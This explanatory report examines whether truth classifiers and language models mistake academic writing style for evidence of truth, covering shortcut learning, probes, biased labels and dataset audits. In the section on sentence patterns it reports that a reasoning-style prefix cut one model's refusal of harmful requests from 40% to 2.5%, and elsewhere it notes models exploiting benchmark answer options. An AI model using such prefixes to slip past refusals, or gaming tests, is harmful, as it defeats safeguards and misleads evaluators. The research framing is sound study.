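# Writing style as a false signal of truth: do classifiers and language models believe text because it sounds scientific?

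## What a truth classifier is, and how style can stand in for truth

A truth classifier is a system that takes a statement or a longer text and labels it true or false, or estimates the probability that it is true. People build truth classifiers to flag misinformation, to grade language models' answers, and to find out whether a language model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. Such a system often receives little besides the wording of the claim, and true texts can differ from false ones in style too. If the true texts in a training set mostly read like journal articles and the false ones mostly like forum posts, a classifier can score well by telling the two styles apart. It will then accept a false claim written like a journal article.

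The standard for calling a claim true must not depend on the claim's style. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models with 817 questions that can lead them to repeat popular misconceptions. It counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false regardless of what astrologers believe. It gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the statement is true.

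### Three kinds of truth classifier

A trained detector learns from labelled texts. An algorithm adjusts the detector's parameters until its outputs match the labels, and the detector can then give a new text a label or a score. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) build misinformation detectors this way from BERT and DeBERTa, two fairly small language models that turn a text into a list of numbers. They leave those models unchanged and train only a small network on top. GPT-judge is a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters that Lin and colleagues trained to grade answers to their own questions. Its training set held about 6,900 reference answers that the researchers wrote and about 15,500 answers that language models wrote and humans labelled. It agreed with human judges 90–96% of the time on answers from models outside that training set.

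A language model can give a verdict without such training. Somebody puts the claim into a prompt, asks whether it is true, and reads the reply. The reply can also yield a probability. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a method named P(True), in which the prompt contains six worked examples followed by the statement as a multiple-choice question. The method takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "true" and "false" and rescales them to add up to one.

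A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text, rather than its reply. Haller and colleagues take the activations at the last token of a statement (a token is a word or piece of a word) and feed them either to a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, or to a three-layer network. The probe still needs labelled statements to learn from. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that uses activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and sorts unambiguous true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

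Accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random true item above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. On simple, regularly phrased statements, Haller's two probes and P(True) all reached at least 0.96 with one Llama model. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of false claims that the classifier judges true, matters more to anyone worried about accepting false claims.

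These numbers don't show what a classifier responds to. Early truth probes failed even on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark, quoted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), therefore suspected that such probes pick up "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". Style may be one such feature.

### What makes a text sound academic

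A register is the variety of language that suits a setting, such as academic, clinical, journalistic or casual. The boundaries between registers are loose, and academic English itself includes several styles. *Grammatical Complexity in Academic English*, by the linguists Biber and Gray, compares a biochemistry article with a piece of literary criticism. Both use specialist vocabulary ("phosphorylation", "interiority"), passive verbs, and many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives. But the biochemists often put nouns before other nouns, as in "vimentin filament separation", while the critic prefers adjectives, as in "psychological interior". A classifier that has learned the style of biomedical abstracts may therefore react differently to literary criticism.

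Some of the best-known marks of academic style are less common than their reputation suggests. In a later chapter, *The historical evolution of phrasal discourse styles in academic writing* (2016), the same linguists report that passives make up about 25% of the finite verbs in academic prose, and nominalisations 10–15% of its nouns. Both figures are higher than in most other registers, but academic prose is most distinctive for its many long noun phrases, which convey information without a verb. The chapter borrows an example from the linguist Michael Halliday, who rewrote "Glass cracks more quickly the harder you press on it" in five steps, ending with "Glass crack growth rate is associated with applied stress magnitude". The final version has one clause instead of two, with a single verb linking two long noun phrases.

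Other marks of scientific style have little to do with grammar. They include hedges such as "may" and "suggests", exact figures, citations and an even tone. All of these are surface cues, meaning properties of the wording that do not settle whether the claim is true. A citation can lead a reader to evidence only if it is real, so the presence of text that looks like a citation is still just a surface cue.

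The knuckle-cracking myth makes a convenient example, since Lin and colleagues list a version of it among GPT-3's false answers. In plain wording the claim runs:

> If you crack your knuckles a lot, you get arthritis in your hands.

In academic wording:

> Habitual cracking of the metacarpophalangeal joints results in the development of arthritis of the hand.

The two sentences are a matched pair that make the same claim, with the same truth value, in different registers. The academic version uses a specialist term for the knuckles, one verb instead of two, and a string of prepositional phrases. It deliberately leaves out hedges and citations. "May be associated with arthritis" would be a weaker claim, which could be true even if the stronger one is false. (Halliday's last sentence has this problem, because an association between stress and crack growth is a weaker claim than the one in his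 first sentence.) A citation would add the claim that some study found the effect. Somebody who wants to isolate style has to leave out hedges and citations or vary them separately.

### Spurious correlation and shortcut learning

In this report, a spurious correlation is an association between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the classifier. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) explains that because the cue does not cause the label, the association can fail when circumstances change.

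The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal definition: a correlation is spurious if it links the label to an input feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its example is a program that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often, so the background predicts the label, but a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. The survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like this one, from those that data collection introduces, as when every waterbird photograph carries the same photographer's signature.

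Academic style could correlate with truth because careful people write more formally, or because whoever assembled the dataset took the true texts from medical journals and the false ones from social media. If the correlation comes only from how the dataset was assembled, there is no reason to expect it in other data.

In shortcut learning, a model relies on such a correlation and learns a rule that works on the training data instead of the property its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In one of its examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal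 token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

A two-by-two example of style and truth is enough to show the same thing. The training set has 500 true and 500 false texts, with 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones in academic style. A new setting has the same number of texts, but half of each class is in academic style.

| | Training: academic | Training: plain | New setting: academic | New setting: plain |
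|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| False | 50 | 450 | 250 | 250 |

A rule that ignores content and labels every academic text true and every plain text false is right about 900 of the 1,000 training texts, or 90%. These are the 450 true academic texts and the 450 false plain ones. Being 90% confident that an academic text is true would even seem justified, since P(true | academic) = 450/500 = 0.9. The AUC is also 0.9 if ties count as half. Testing on a random held-out portion of the texts would not reveal that the rule ignores content, because style and truth are just as strongly correlated there.

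In the new setting, the rule classifies 250 true and 250 false texts correctly, an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than random guessing. Its false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 50%, and it accepts every false academic text. It also did this in training, but there were only 50 such texts, so the failure was hard to see in the average.

This is why each cell of the grid needs its own score. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn to pick the wrong tool, uses a framework by Sagawa and colleagues in which each combination of label and cue forms a group. The framework compares the average error with the error in the worst group. For the style-only rule on the training set, the average error is 10% and the worst-group error is 100%.

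The correlation can also reverse. If 10% of the true texts and 90% of the false ones were academic, the same rule would score 10%, far worse than guessing. Wan, Wu and colleagues build this reversal into their tests by pairing a cue with one label in the training data and mostly with the opposite label in the test data.

An easier check is the claim-only baseline, a model given the claim or answer but not the question or the evidence needed to judge it. If it beats chance by a wide margin, the label may be predictable from the wording. The check is not conclusive, because a baseline built on a language model may have learned some of the answers in pretraining.

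The grid shows only that a system could use style as a shortcut. Whether a given system does so has to be tested, and there is some evidence that models don't favor scientific-looking text. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a contested question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with two web passages that gave opposite answers, and recorded which passage the model's answer followed. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to find convincing, mostly had no effect or made models slightly less likely to follow a passage. An opening line saying that the passage was about the question made them much more likely to follow it. However, the models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, date from 2023, and choosing between two passages is a different task from judging one claim.

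### When style is legitimate evidence

If writers in a register really are more reliable, a reader who ignores the register throws information away. Bayes' rule says how much the information is worth. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds of true after seeing the style = odds before × P(academic | true) / P(academic | false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in the training set. With equal numbers of true and false texts, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 9 to 1, which matches the earlier probability of 0.9. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses an additive scale for experimental findings, where the weight of a piece of evidence is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Here that change is ln 9, or about 2.2, whatever the starting odds.

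So a reader who knows only that a text is academic, and who finds it in the setting that produced these numbers, should give it a 0.9 probability of being true. This inference is sound, but it no longer holds if the reader knows more about the text or finds it in a different setting.

Inferring truth from style depends partly on the rates staying the same. Suppose the likelihood ratio stays at 9 but only one text in ten is true. The odds are then 1/9 × 9 = 1, so an academic text has an even chance of being true. Or suppose the classes stay equal but writers of false texts use academic style in 60% of cases. The ratio drops to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the probability that an academic text is true drops to 0.6. This second change is plausible now that language models can produce the style on request. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) argues that these models may change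 who can easily produce polished scientific prose. If so, polish may come to reveal less about the writer.

The other condition is that the reader has no better evidence. Somebody who knows the subject might give the knuckle claim a 2% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 49, or about 16%. The claim is still probably false, and a classifier that outputs 0.9 is giving the style more weight than everything else.

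Even 16% is too high, because the ratio of 9 describes texts on all subjects. The relevant ratio is how much more often people would word *this* claim academically if it were true than if it were false. That ratio may be close to 1 for an old myth that doctors also discuss. It is exactly 1 for a sentence that somebody deliberately reworded from a plain version, because they would have reworded it the same way whether it was true or false.

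In real papers, style seems to be only a modest signal of scientific fraud. Braud and Søgaard (2017), in *Is writing style predictive of scientific fraud?*, re-examined an earlier experiment that seemed to show that style predicts fraud. They found that its testing procedure had probably overstated the effect slightly, though simple models could still do better than the original one. More abstract features, such as linguistic complexity and the structure of the argument, did not help. Fraudulent papers did contain fewer comparisons and different kinds of hedging. But fraudulent and honest papers are both written in academic register, so telling them apart takes finer cues than the register.

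Believing the more formal text may be ordinary trust in sources rather than a bias, if a language model has learned from the text it has read which kinds of writer tend to be right. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models learn to separate truth from falsehood in roughly this way. They hypothesize that truthful sources share features, formality among them, and that the model groups these sources into a "persona". They could predict somewhat better than chance whether a model named Alpaca would answer a question truthfully, using only its activations on the question. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. But they say that without knowing what the shared features are, and whether they are spurious, one cannot conclude that the model has robustly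 learned what is true.

The objection seems right that a classifier does not make a mistake merely by scoring the academic half of a matched pair somewhat higher, since it has no information showing that the sentence is a rewrite. Rational trust in a register is about as strong as the register's actual record in that setting justifies, and it weakens when that record worsens. Better information, such as the author's name or firm knowledge of the claim, overrides it. A classifier using style as a shortcut gives the same answer regardless of the register's record or anything else known.

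To tell whether the source or the wording affects credibility, a test has to vary them separately. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) does this by attributing profound-sounding but meaningless statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader, then repeating the test with equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. With the physics vocabulary, the spiritual leader's credibility rating fell in all twelve comparisons, by 0.40 to 4.60 points on a seven-point scale, while the scientist's changed little. The paper interprets this as a matter of fit between speaker and subject, since the models found a spiritual leader believable on New-Age themes but not on physics.

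The knuckle pair names no source, and the facts are well known, so trust in sources is a poor justification for accepting the academic version. Rejecting the plain version isn't enough to show that a classifier can recognize false claims, because a rule based only on style would reject it too, along with every true claim in plain words. A test therefore needs pairs of true claims as well as pairs of false ones.

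## How a classifier comes to learn style instead of truth

On the training texts in the two-by-two grid, the style-only rule scores 90%, but a rule based on truth would score 100%. Training can still settle on style, partly because style is much easier to detect. A language model may also associate some styles with reliability before anyone turns it into a truth classifier, and the people who label the data may be swayed by scientific wording themselves.

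### Style is easier to detect than truth

Suppose every true text in a training set is academic and every false one is plain. A classifier can then label every text correctly by judging either its truth or its style, so the labels don't favor learning one over the other. What it learns depends on which property it can extract more easily. Academic style shows in almost every sentence, whereas judging truth takes knowledge that the wording doesn't contain.

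An informal experiment from 2026 measured which property classifiers learn when two properties coincide in the training data. It covered 37 features of text, including formal register, jargon, hedging, and whether the passage asserts something false. For each pair of features, the researchers made a grid of four kinds of passage, trained a classifier on two opposite cells, and tested it on the other two. In one grid, a classifier trained to tell Spanish code from English prose was tested on Spanish prose and English code. It sorted them by language, not by whether they were code.

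The 37 features form 666 pairs, and 663 of them gave a workable grid. Each grid has two ways to choose the training cells, for 1,326 training contests in total. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The researchers either fine-tuned it (trained all its parameters further on the labelled passages) or trained a probe on its activations. Another language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes so that topic could not predict the label.

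For each contest, the researchers averaged the log-odds of the classifier's answers over the two test cells, which shows which feature the classifier follows and how decisively. They found that they could give each feature a single number, its strength, such that

average log-odds in favour of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

This works like a chess rating, where the gap between two players predicts the result. If A had a strength of 8 and B a strength of 3 (invented numbers), the gap of 5 means the classifier should favour A at odds of about 150 to 1. To test this, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the rest, and predicted the missing result. They predicted the right winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

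Lying was among the weakest features, and the language of the passage was among the strongest. In one contest, the classifier was trained to separate emotional false passages from flat-toned true ones. It was then given a flat-toned passage in which every sentence was blatantly false, beginning with the claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier grouped it with the flat-toned true passages, at odds of about 270 to 1.

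A detached tone is only one mark of academic writing. In the researchers' worked examples, lying loses to emotional tone and first-person voice, but the examples don't cover formal register, jargon or hedging. Lying's low rating suggests that formal register and jargon would beat it too, though the researchers don't report that result.

For probes, a little geometry explains why the stronger feature wins. Average a passage's activations into one point. Suppose that changing its style from plain to academic moves this point by a vector **s**, and changing its content from false to true moves it by a vector **t**. The centres of the two training classes, true academic and false plain, then differ by **s** + **t**, and a simple probe scores a passage by how far it lies in that direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, a false academic passage lies at (**s** − **t**)/2, so its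 score is

(**s** + **t**) · (**s** − **t**)/2 = (|**s**|² − |**t**|²)/2

The probe gives a passage a positive score, and so calls it true, whenever style moves the activations further than truth does. This derivation assumes that the effects of style and truth add together, which is only approximately right. The measurements roughly fit this account, since a feature's strength for probes depended mostly on how far it moved the average activations. For fine-tuned classifiers this link was much looser, and the researchers could not work out why.

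The two methods also responded differently to instructions. The researchers rewrote the prompt to name the feature they wanted, for instance by asking the classifier to judge only how many specific figures a passage contained. This usually moved fine-tuned classifiers towards the named feature, and with a 27-billion-parameter model it worked even for lying. Probes hardly moved, even though the instruction came before the passage they read, so a clear description of the task may not fix a probe trained on data with a style shortcut. Exaggerating the losing feature, for instance by making the lies more extreme, also affected fine-tuned classifiers more, shifting them by an average of 3.7 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.22 for probes.

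In real data the correlation is seldom perfect. The grid with 90% of true texts in academic style also contains 100 texts that break the pattern, and these push a classifier towards truth. In the experiment, the number of these counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. When the researchers added a third cell to the training set, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier also got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. But this failed once the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7, and the failures were mostly contests involving behaviours such as lying. So the experiment probably exaggerates how completely a classifier would learn style instead of truth from ordinary data, but it also suggests that a classifier needs more counterexamples to learn truth than to learn most other features.

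An AI system carried out most of the work to human instructions, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. They worry most about the passages, which were generated automatically. The ranking carried over to other models, almost unchanged for probes and somewhat less closely for fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model. But testing more models wouldn't expose a flaw in the passages, because every model read the same ones.

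A classifier that follows style may still hold usable information about truth. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* tests image and text classifiers for this kind of hidden information by retraining only the last layer on data in which the spurious correlation no longer holds. If the retrained classifier does well, the earlier layers must already have extracted the intended feature, and the original last layer used it poorly.

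### What a language model learns about sources in pretraining

Most truth classifiers start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, most of it without labels for who wrote it or how reliable they are. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in language models, argues that if models learn to tell sources apart at all, they must do it primarily through "superficial stylistic cues". This argument is based on how pretraining works, and the benchmark does not test it directly.

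The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues explains how such cues could become tied to truth. Grouping similar sources, which they call "agents", helps a model predict the next word, because it can infer the writer's group from the start of a text and continue accordingly. The feature a group shares need not be truth. If the truthful agents also write formally, the model may group a false claim written formally with theirs.

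Joshi and colleagues' probe on Alpaca's activations fits this account. It reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%. Since its input included only the question, they conclude that it probably picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

The evidence from fine-tuning is weaker than the jump from 39% to 74% truthful answers suggests. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the jump. But many of the test questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could learn that pattern without learning anything about truthful writers. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers clearly lowered the share on that set, to 31%.

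Joshi and colleagues tested whether the grouping of agents matters by training small models from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each equation began with an agent's name and used an operator with two possible meanings, one of which the researchers had declared true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one dataset, two agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other dataset, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group.

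Probes predicted the truthfulness of the model's answers better when the data contained such groups. In a further test, the researchers left one operator out of the training data for some of the agents. If the data contained a truthful group, the model gave the operator's true meaning for truthful agents it had never seen use it. Without such a group, it gave the false meaning even for the most truthful agent, apparently because the most similar agent in the training data had been wrong about that operator. Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the same activations, which suggests that the models computed both and then selected one.

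The arithmetic experiment shows that a model can group sources by their record and generalise from it. It doesn't show that models use style to do so, because every equation named its agent and no agent wrote more formally than another. A model reading the web would have to infer the source from the text.

A source's reputation can also affect what a model learns. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of these aliases. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while definitions with the second tag contradicted them. For example, if a definition with the first tag said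 that "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, then xyz was a queen in the answers. In the next stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases with the same tags, but no questions about those aliases. It still answered more questions correctly about the new aliases with the reliable tag than about those with the unreliable tag.

In the most worrying result, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a tag that was right 95% of the time. When they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it relied more on false definitions with this tag than on true definitions with an unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions.

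If academic style worked like such a tag, a model would learn false claims from scholarly-looking pages more readily than the same claims from a forum. It might then accept those claims in plain wording too, so a comparison of matched pairs would not detect the effect. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues used toy data, and their tags were far more distinct than any style. The differences were small, and it remains unexplained why the model did better on direct questions about what an alias stood for with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one. They compared Wikipedia with the message board 4chan only to illustrate the idea and did not test it experimentally.

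Models can also learn to separate true from false without relying on wording. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that false statements tend to cluster. In a collection of news articles, two mentions of events in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects a false statement can therefore better predict the next statement.

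The researchers built this into an artificial dataset in which each example held two facts, either both correct or both with random answers. A model with a single layer memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. Only after about 7,500 batches could a simple probe on its activations separate true examples from false ones. The delay makes sense given how little the model gains. If a share ρ of the examples is true, then knowing whether an example is true saves the model at most

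H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second answer. That is a full bit if half the examples are false, but only about 0.08 bits at the 99% that this experiment used.

So style isn't necessary for a model to represent truth. But Ravfogel and colleagues point out that in natural text, truth is mixed with style, topic and frequency, and they say the truth signal that doesn't depend on vocabulary emerges more slowly. In their dataset, "truth" just means the most frequent answer for a subject, so a widespread myth would count as true however it was worded.

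*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) also removes frequency as a cue. In its main datasets each problem appears twice in the same format, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one, so a model that only copied frequencies would prefer neither. In a control experiment where the errors followed a rule that the model could learn, it still gave the correct answer more weight. This is further evidence that something other than style can favour truth, at least for problems where right answers follow from a rule. Many factual claims, including the one about knuckles, don't follow from a rule.

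Naming sources reduces a model's need to infer them from style. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address in front of it during most of pretraining. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes showed that they mainly serve to group documents by source, so the model doesn't need to recognise the name. It is still unclear whether such training makes a model less influenced by scholarly wording. Newer tests of source trust, such as the Learn2Discern benchmark discussed in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, attribute answers to real news sites and check whether a model misjudges a site's reliability or fails to act on a correct judgement. Because these tests name the site, they don't measure what a model infers from style alone.

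### Sentence patterns can outweigh meaning

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) show more directly that the form of a sentence can displace its content, though they studied subject areas rather than truth. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on pairs of related names such as Paris and France. Each kind of relation, such as country or occupation, had its own grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately vague, as in one pattern for countries, "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The models therefore had to rely on the names to complete each pair, but the pattern indicated what kind of answer to expect.

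The researchers then varied the prompts. Some kept the grammatical pattern but replaced the words with synonyms, antonyms or random words, while others kept the meaning and changed the pattern. They also put pairs of names into patterns from a different subject area. The accuracies for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, were:

| Prompt | Pattern from the usual area | Pattern from another area |
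|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase in a new pattern | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy on the exact wording fell by an average of 0.51 across the six models that Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned when the pattern came from another area. (Their abstract gives 0.51 without explaining it, but the figure matches this fall, not the accuracy that remained.) The models could complete the pairs in the usual pattern. Simple memorisation can't explain the fall, because a model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would answer "France" in any pattern.

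The antonym row is limited evidence that the models ignored meaning altogether, because one of the antonym prompts, "lack a superficial detachment with", is a double negative that hardly reverses the original. The models also scored low with random words, so the grammatical pattern was not enough by itself.

Similar drops appeared in models that the researchers hadn't trained. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.69 to 0.36 outside the patterns where it had done well. But Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative, because they can't confirm that its training data contained those patterns. The evidence is firmer for OLMo-2, whose training data is public. Adding a phrase typical of reasoning exercises to the start of 1,000 harmful requests cut one OLMo-2 model's refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. Presumably the model had rarely seen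 a refusal follow that phrase.

Although the models had extensive pretraining, fine-tuning on about 21,600 examples was enough to make their answers depend on grammar. Fine-tuning a truth classifier on data in which true claims are written in the long noun phrases of academic prose could plausibly make its verdicts depend on grammar too, but nobody has shown this by varying such grammatical patterns in data labeled for truth.

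### Labellers can pass on their own bias

In the examples so far, the labels have been correct and style has only correlated with them. If people label texts by reading them, their response to scientific wording can also affect the labels. GPT-judge, for instance, was trained partly on answers labelled by humans.

Psychologists have found that irrelevant scientific material can impress readers. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with added neuroscience that was irrelevant to the logic. Laypeople and neuroscience students found explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, especially the bad ones, but experts did not. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found a similar effect in 2015. In a 2012 experiment by Kimmo Eriksson, 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged the research in two abstracts, one of which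 had an extra sentence containing a meaningless equation. They tended to rate the research in that abstract more highly, though people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

Neither neuroscience nor an equation is purely stylistic, since both add content to the text. The participants also rated how satisfying an explanation was or how good the research seemed, not whether a claim was true. Still, the experiments suggest that labellers without expertise in a subject are the most likely to favour text that displays its outward signs.

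Experts also have trouble recognising false claims presented in a professional form. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in which 20 physicians at four German hospitals each read four medical abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made false claims backed by plausible explanations. The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 true abstracts they read and 23 of the 40 false ones. If intending to act counts as accepting the claim, their false acceptance rate was 58%. The likelihood ratio was 0.775/0.575, or 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.85. The interval includes 1, so their decisions may have carried no information about truth.

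The study used only polished abstracts, with no plain versions of the same claims, so it can't show whether the physicians responded to the style, as Yesil argues, or simply lacked the knowledge to spot the errors. Grammar scores were about the same for abstracts they would act on and those they wouldn't. The physicians gave higher scores for structure to the abstracts they would act on, but they may have done so because they already believed them. The study is good evidence that a physician's judgment of an abstract can be a poor truth label, but weak evidence that style is the reason.

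A made-up example shows the effect of biased labels. Take 1,000 texts, 250 for each combination of style (plain or academic) and truth (true or false), so that style and truth are unrelated. Suppose labellers accept 80% of the true plain texts and 20% of the false plain ones, but 90% of the true academic texts and 60% of the false academic ones. They then label 75% of the academic texts true and only 50% of the plain ones, so the labels correlate with style even though half the texts in each style are true.

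A classifier that judged every text correctly would agree with these labels on 725 of the 1,000 texts, while one that judged the plain texts correctly but marked every academic text as true would agree on 775. Training would therefore favour the second classifier, which would also score higher on a test set labelled by the same people. Collecting more texts would not help, nor would balancing the styles, since they are already balanced. Reward models, which learn from human ratings to score a chatbot's answers, have the same problem, and this may be one reason why some of them favour jargon. To notice the error, somebody has to check the labels against something other than the labellers' impression of the text.

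## Checking labelled data for style cues

A claim-only baseline is a good first test of how well a dataset's wording predicts its labels, and is worth running before training a truth classifier on the data or trusting a benchmark score.

### What claims reveal on their own

FEVER is a fact-verification dataset that pairs claims with evidence that supports them, refutes them or doesn't settle the matter. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims without the evidence. The model labelled 61.7% of the claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same label. It came within about 8 points of a leading system that also read the evidence.

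Negation gave many of the labels away. In the training set, 83% of the claims containing "did not" had the label "refuted", as did 90% of those containing "yet to". People had produced the false claims by altering existing ones, and adding a negation is an easy way to do that. To find such phrases, Schuster and colleagues ranked them by local mutual information:

LMI(phrase, label) = P(phrase, label) × log [P(label | phrase) / P(label)]

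The logarithm is large when a phrase makes a label much more likely than usual. Multiplying by P(phrase, label) keeps very rare phrases from topping the ranking. The ranking takes minutes to compute and is a good first check for any labelled dataset.

BERT might also have learned some of the answers in pretraining, which included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained an older model twice. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones, so information from pretraining probably explains little of the result.

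The researchers then built a test set in which the claim alone gives no clue to the label. One original pair combines the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor with supporting evidence. They wrote a second pair, with the claim that he is an American actor and evidence supporting that claim. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, both labelled refuted. Every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a rule based only on the claim is right exactly half the time. BERT with access to the evidence scored 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims but only 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

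Real-world claims can have the same problem as FEVER's, which people wrote for the dataset. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that on MultiFC and Liar-Plus, a model trained on the claims alone did better than one that was also given the accompanying text. That text isn't really evidence for or against the claim, so the result is less serious than it sounds. Still, a detector trained on these collections can use little besides the claim's wording and what it learned in earlier training.

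The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' set of questions about misconceptions, offered one true answer and several false ones, which were often paraphrases of each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree, which picks the odd one out and eliminates paraphrases, could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. Lin, Chua and Evans responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) with a binary version that has one true and one false answer per question, similar in format and length where possible. Nearly all models did better on the binary version, whereas models that had been exploiting the extra options would be expected to do worse. This evidence may not apply to newer models, because *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026), which tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks,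 found that reasoning models are especially good at using the answer options.

The binary version didn't solve the problem either. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it chose correctly 83% of the time. Fine-tuning isn't always necessary. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) prompted four models with only the answer options from three other datasets, and the models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases.

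### An audit that cannot know the answers

It is hard to say what the 83% means. Qwen3-4B might have picked up on style, but it might also have known that swallowed watermelon seeds don't grow in your stomach. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, avoid this ambiguity by using a classifier too simple to know anything. Their audit goes as follows:

1. Choose a few features that describe the wording and cannot encode whether a claim is true, such as its length. Embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a language model turns a text) are unsuitable, since they can carry knowledge of the subject.
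2. Compute the features from the claim or answer alone, leaving out the question and the evidence.
3. Put the features on a common scale and fit a logistic regression to the labels.
4. Cross-validate: divide the data into five parts, or folds, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Both members of a pair must go into the same fold. They resemble each other and always have opposite labels, so a classifier that trained on one could learn something about the other.
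5. Report the AUC and compare it with what chance produces. For paired data, randomly swap the labels within pairs, run the audit again, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these runs whose AUC is at least as high as the real one.
6. Run the audit again without each feature in turn, then without each group of related features, to find out which cues matter.

Their own list has six features: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it hedges, how many words it has, their average length, and the type–token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total). On the 790 pairs of binary TruthfulQA, these features separated true answers from false ones with an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUC of 0.715. Randomly swapping the labels gave AUCs averaging 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so 0.715 is far above what chance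 would produce.

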